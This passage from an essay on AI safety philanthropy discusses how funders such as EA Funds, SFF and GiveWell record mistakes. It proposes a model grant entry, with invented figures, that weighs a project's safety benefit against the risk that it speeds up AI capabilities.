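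EA Funds, a smaller funder that manages pooled donations, has closed its Long-Term Future Fund. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers were stepping back and felt donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. Its replacement, launched in August 2026, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Tolerating failure makes sense for small, speculative grants, but that policy deals with wasted money and leaves open what the fund would do about a project that succeeded and sped up AI.

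Outside reviewers can check a grantmaker's judgement. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 but has not yet evaluated its replacement, according to its page *Effective Altruism Funds*. There is less public evidence about the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes some of Tallinn's money. SFF has asked applicants for a long attachment to help reviewers and offered faster "speculation grants", but it does not seem to have published a policy on capabilities spillover or a list of its own mistakes.

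GiveWell is much more open about its mistakes. Its public list, last updated in November 2025, has more than 40 entries. In the detailed ones, GiveWell explains how it fell short and what it did in response, and dates each update. An entry about failing to publish research has been open since 2018. In the latest update, GiveWell reported that 22 grant pages were still unpublished more than three months after approval.

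Safety funders could copy this format, but GiveWell's rule for choosing entries would miss most of the harm discussed here. GiveWell tries to list mistakes that were preventable and that it learned from, and most of these are errors in research, publishing or communication. Acceleration often comes from a grant that seemed reasonable and did what the funder hoped, so nobody would list the grant as a mistake.

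GiveWell's reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, are a better model. Staff usually conduct them two to three years after a grant and compare the results with their original expectations. They also treat a better result than expected as an error, because it means they might be giving too little to similar programmes. GiveWell started these reviews late, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation had not always assessed past work as well as it should have.

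### A model entry

A safety funder could combine a lookback with a forecast of harm. The following entry uses invented figures for an invented project that traces a model's behaviour to the training data that caused it.

| Field | What the funder writes before approving the grant |
|---|---|
| Grant | $600,000 for three researchers over two years, starting in January 2027 |
| Expected benefit | There is a 10% chance that developers use the method to remove data that teaches models to deceive, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.001 points. |
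| Likely route to capabilities | Companies could use the method to find the data that makes models most capable. The chance is 25%, which includes every case where the method improves safety. |
| Counterfactual | Another group would probably publish a similar method 18 months later. The estimates of benefit and acceleration cover only the difference the grant makes. |
| Acceleration | If companies use the method, powerful AI arrives one day sooner, with a range of zero to four days. The expected acceleration is a quarter of a day, with a range of zero to one day. |
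| Conflicts of interest | The investigator used to work with one of the researchers. The foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company that might use the method. |
| Review dates | January 2028 and January 2030, or sooner if a company announces that it uses the method |
| Evidence that would change the verdict | Worse: a company uses the method to cut training costs, and nobody uses it for safety. Better: an outside group uses it to find a cause of deception that other tests missed. Closer to zero: someone else publishes the same method within months. |

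If each lost week adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, losing a quarter of a day adds about 0.0004 points. The grant removes 0.001 points, so it then reduces risk by a net 0.0006 points. At the top of the acceleration range, it adds 0.0014 points, so it does slightly more harm than good.

Whether the grant is worth making also depends on how much risk each lost week adds. With the central estimate of acceleration, it must be less than 0.028 points. Greenblatt's figures imply a crude rate of 0.13 points, which would rule the grant out. A funder near the threshold could ask the researchers to share the method with safety teams first and publish it later, which might reduce the acceleration without losing much of the benefit.

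Someone other than the investigator should estimate the acceleration, since the investigator probably wants the grant to go ahead. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, and says that many staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. The funder should also disclose its donors' investments in AI companies, because a donor can profit from the capabilities that the funder records as a harm.

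At each review, staff should add a new verdict and leave the original unchanged. Readers can then distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. If the funder pays for only part of a project, it should count the same share of the benefit and the harm.

Publishing the whole entry could show companies how to use the research. The public version could leave out technical details but keep the estimates, conflicts and review dates. The funder should also let the researchers check a draft. GiveWell had always done this for its charity reviews. It decided to do the same for blog posts and other public content after readers mistook its tentative views for confident criticism, which made the groups it discussed unnecessarily hostile.

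### Different decisions need different entries

A funder choosing its next grant needs only a short version of the record, covering what the new money would change. If each entry took two hours, covering the roughly 200 technical safety grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 would have taken 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. An organisation whose spending in this area rose from $46 million to $157 million that year could spare that time, and it could write less about small grants with no obvious way of advancing capabilities.

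A reviewer needs many entries to judge a grantmaker's skill. Suppose someone makes 20 unrelated grants and gives each a 25% chance of advancing capabilities. If those estimates are accurate, about five grants should do so. If 12 do, the grantmaker has probably underestimated the danger, even if several of the projects also improved safety. If none do, the grantmaker may be too pessimistic and rejecting good projects. The reviewer should therefore check a sample of rejected applications too, some of which other funders will have supported. Otherwise, a grantmaker could avoid any recorded harm by approving only projects that achieve nothing.

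Even 20 entries are weak evidence about whether to fund unusual research at all, because the results that matter are rare. Suppose each of 50 unrelated projects has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 80 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Each is worth 1.2 units on average, so the programme is worth 60. Yet the programme has about a 36% chance of producing no success, about a 40% chance of producing at least one large harm, and a 15% chance of producing harm and no success.

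A funder who closed the programme after its first bad result would often be closing a good programme. To decide whether to continue it, the funder would need to pool evidence from many years and other funders, and reconsider the 1% and 2% estimates. If the true chance of harm were 3%, each project would be worth −0.4 on average, and 50 results would often be too few to show the difference.
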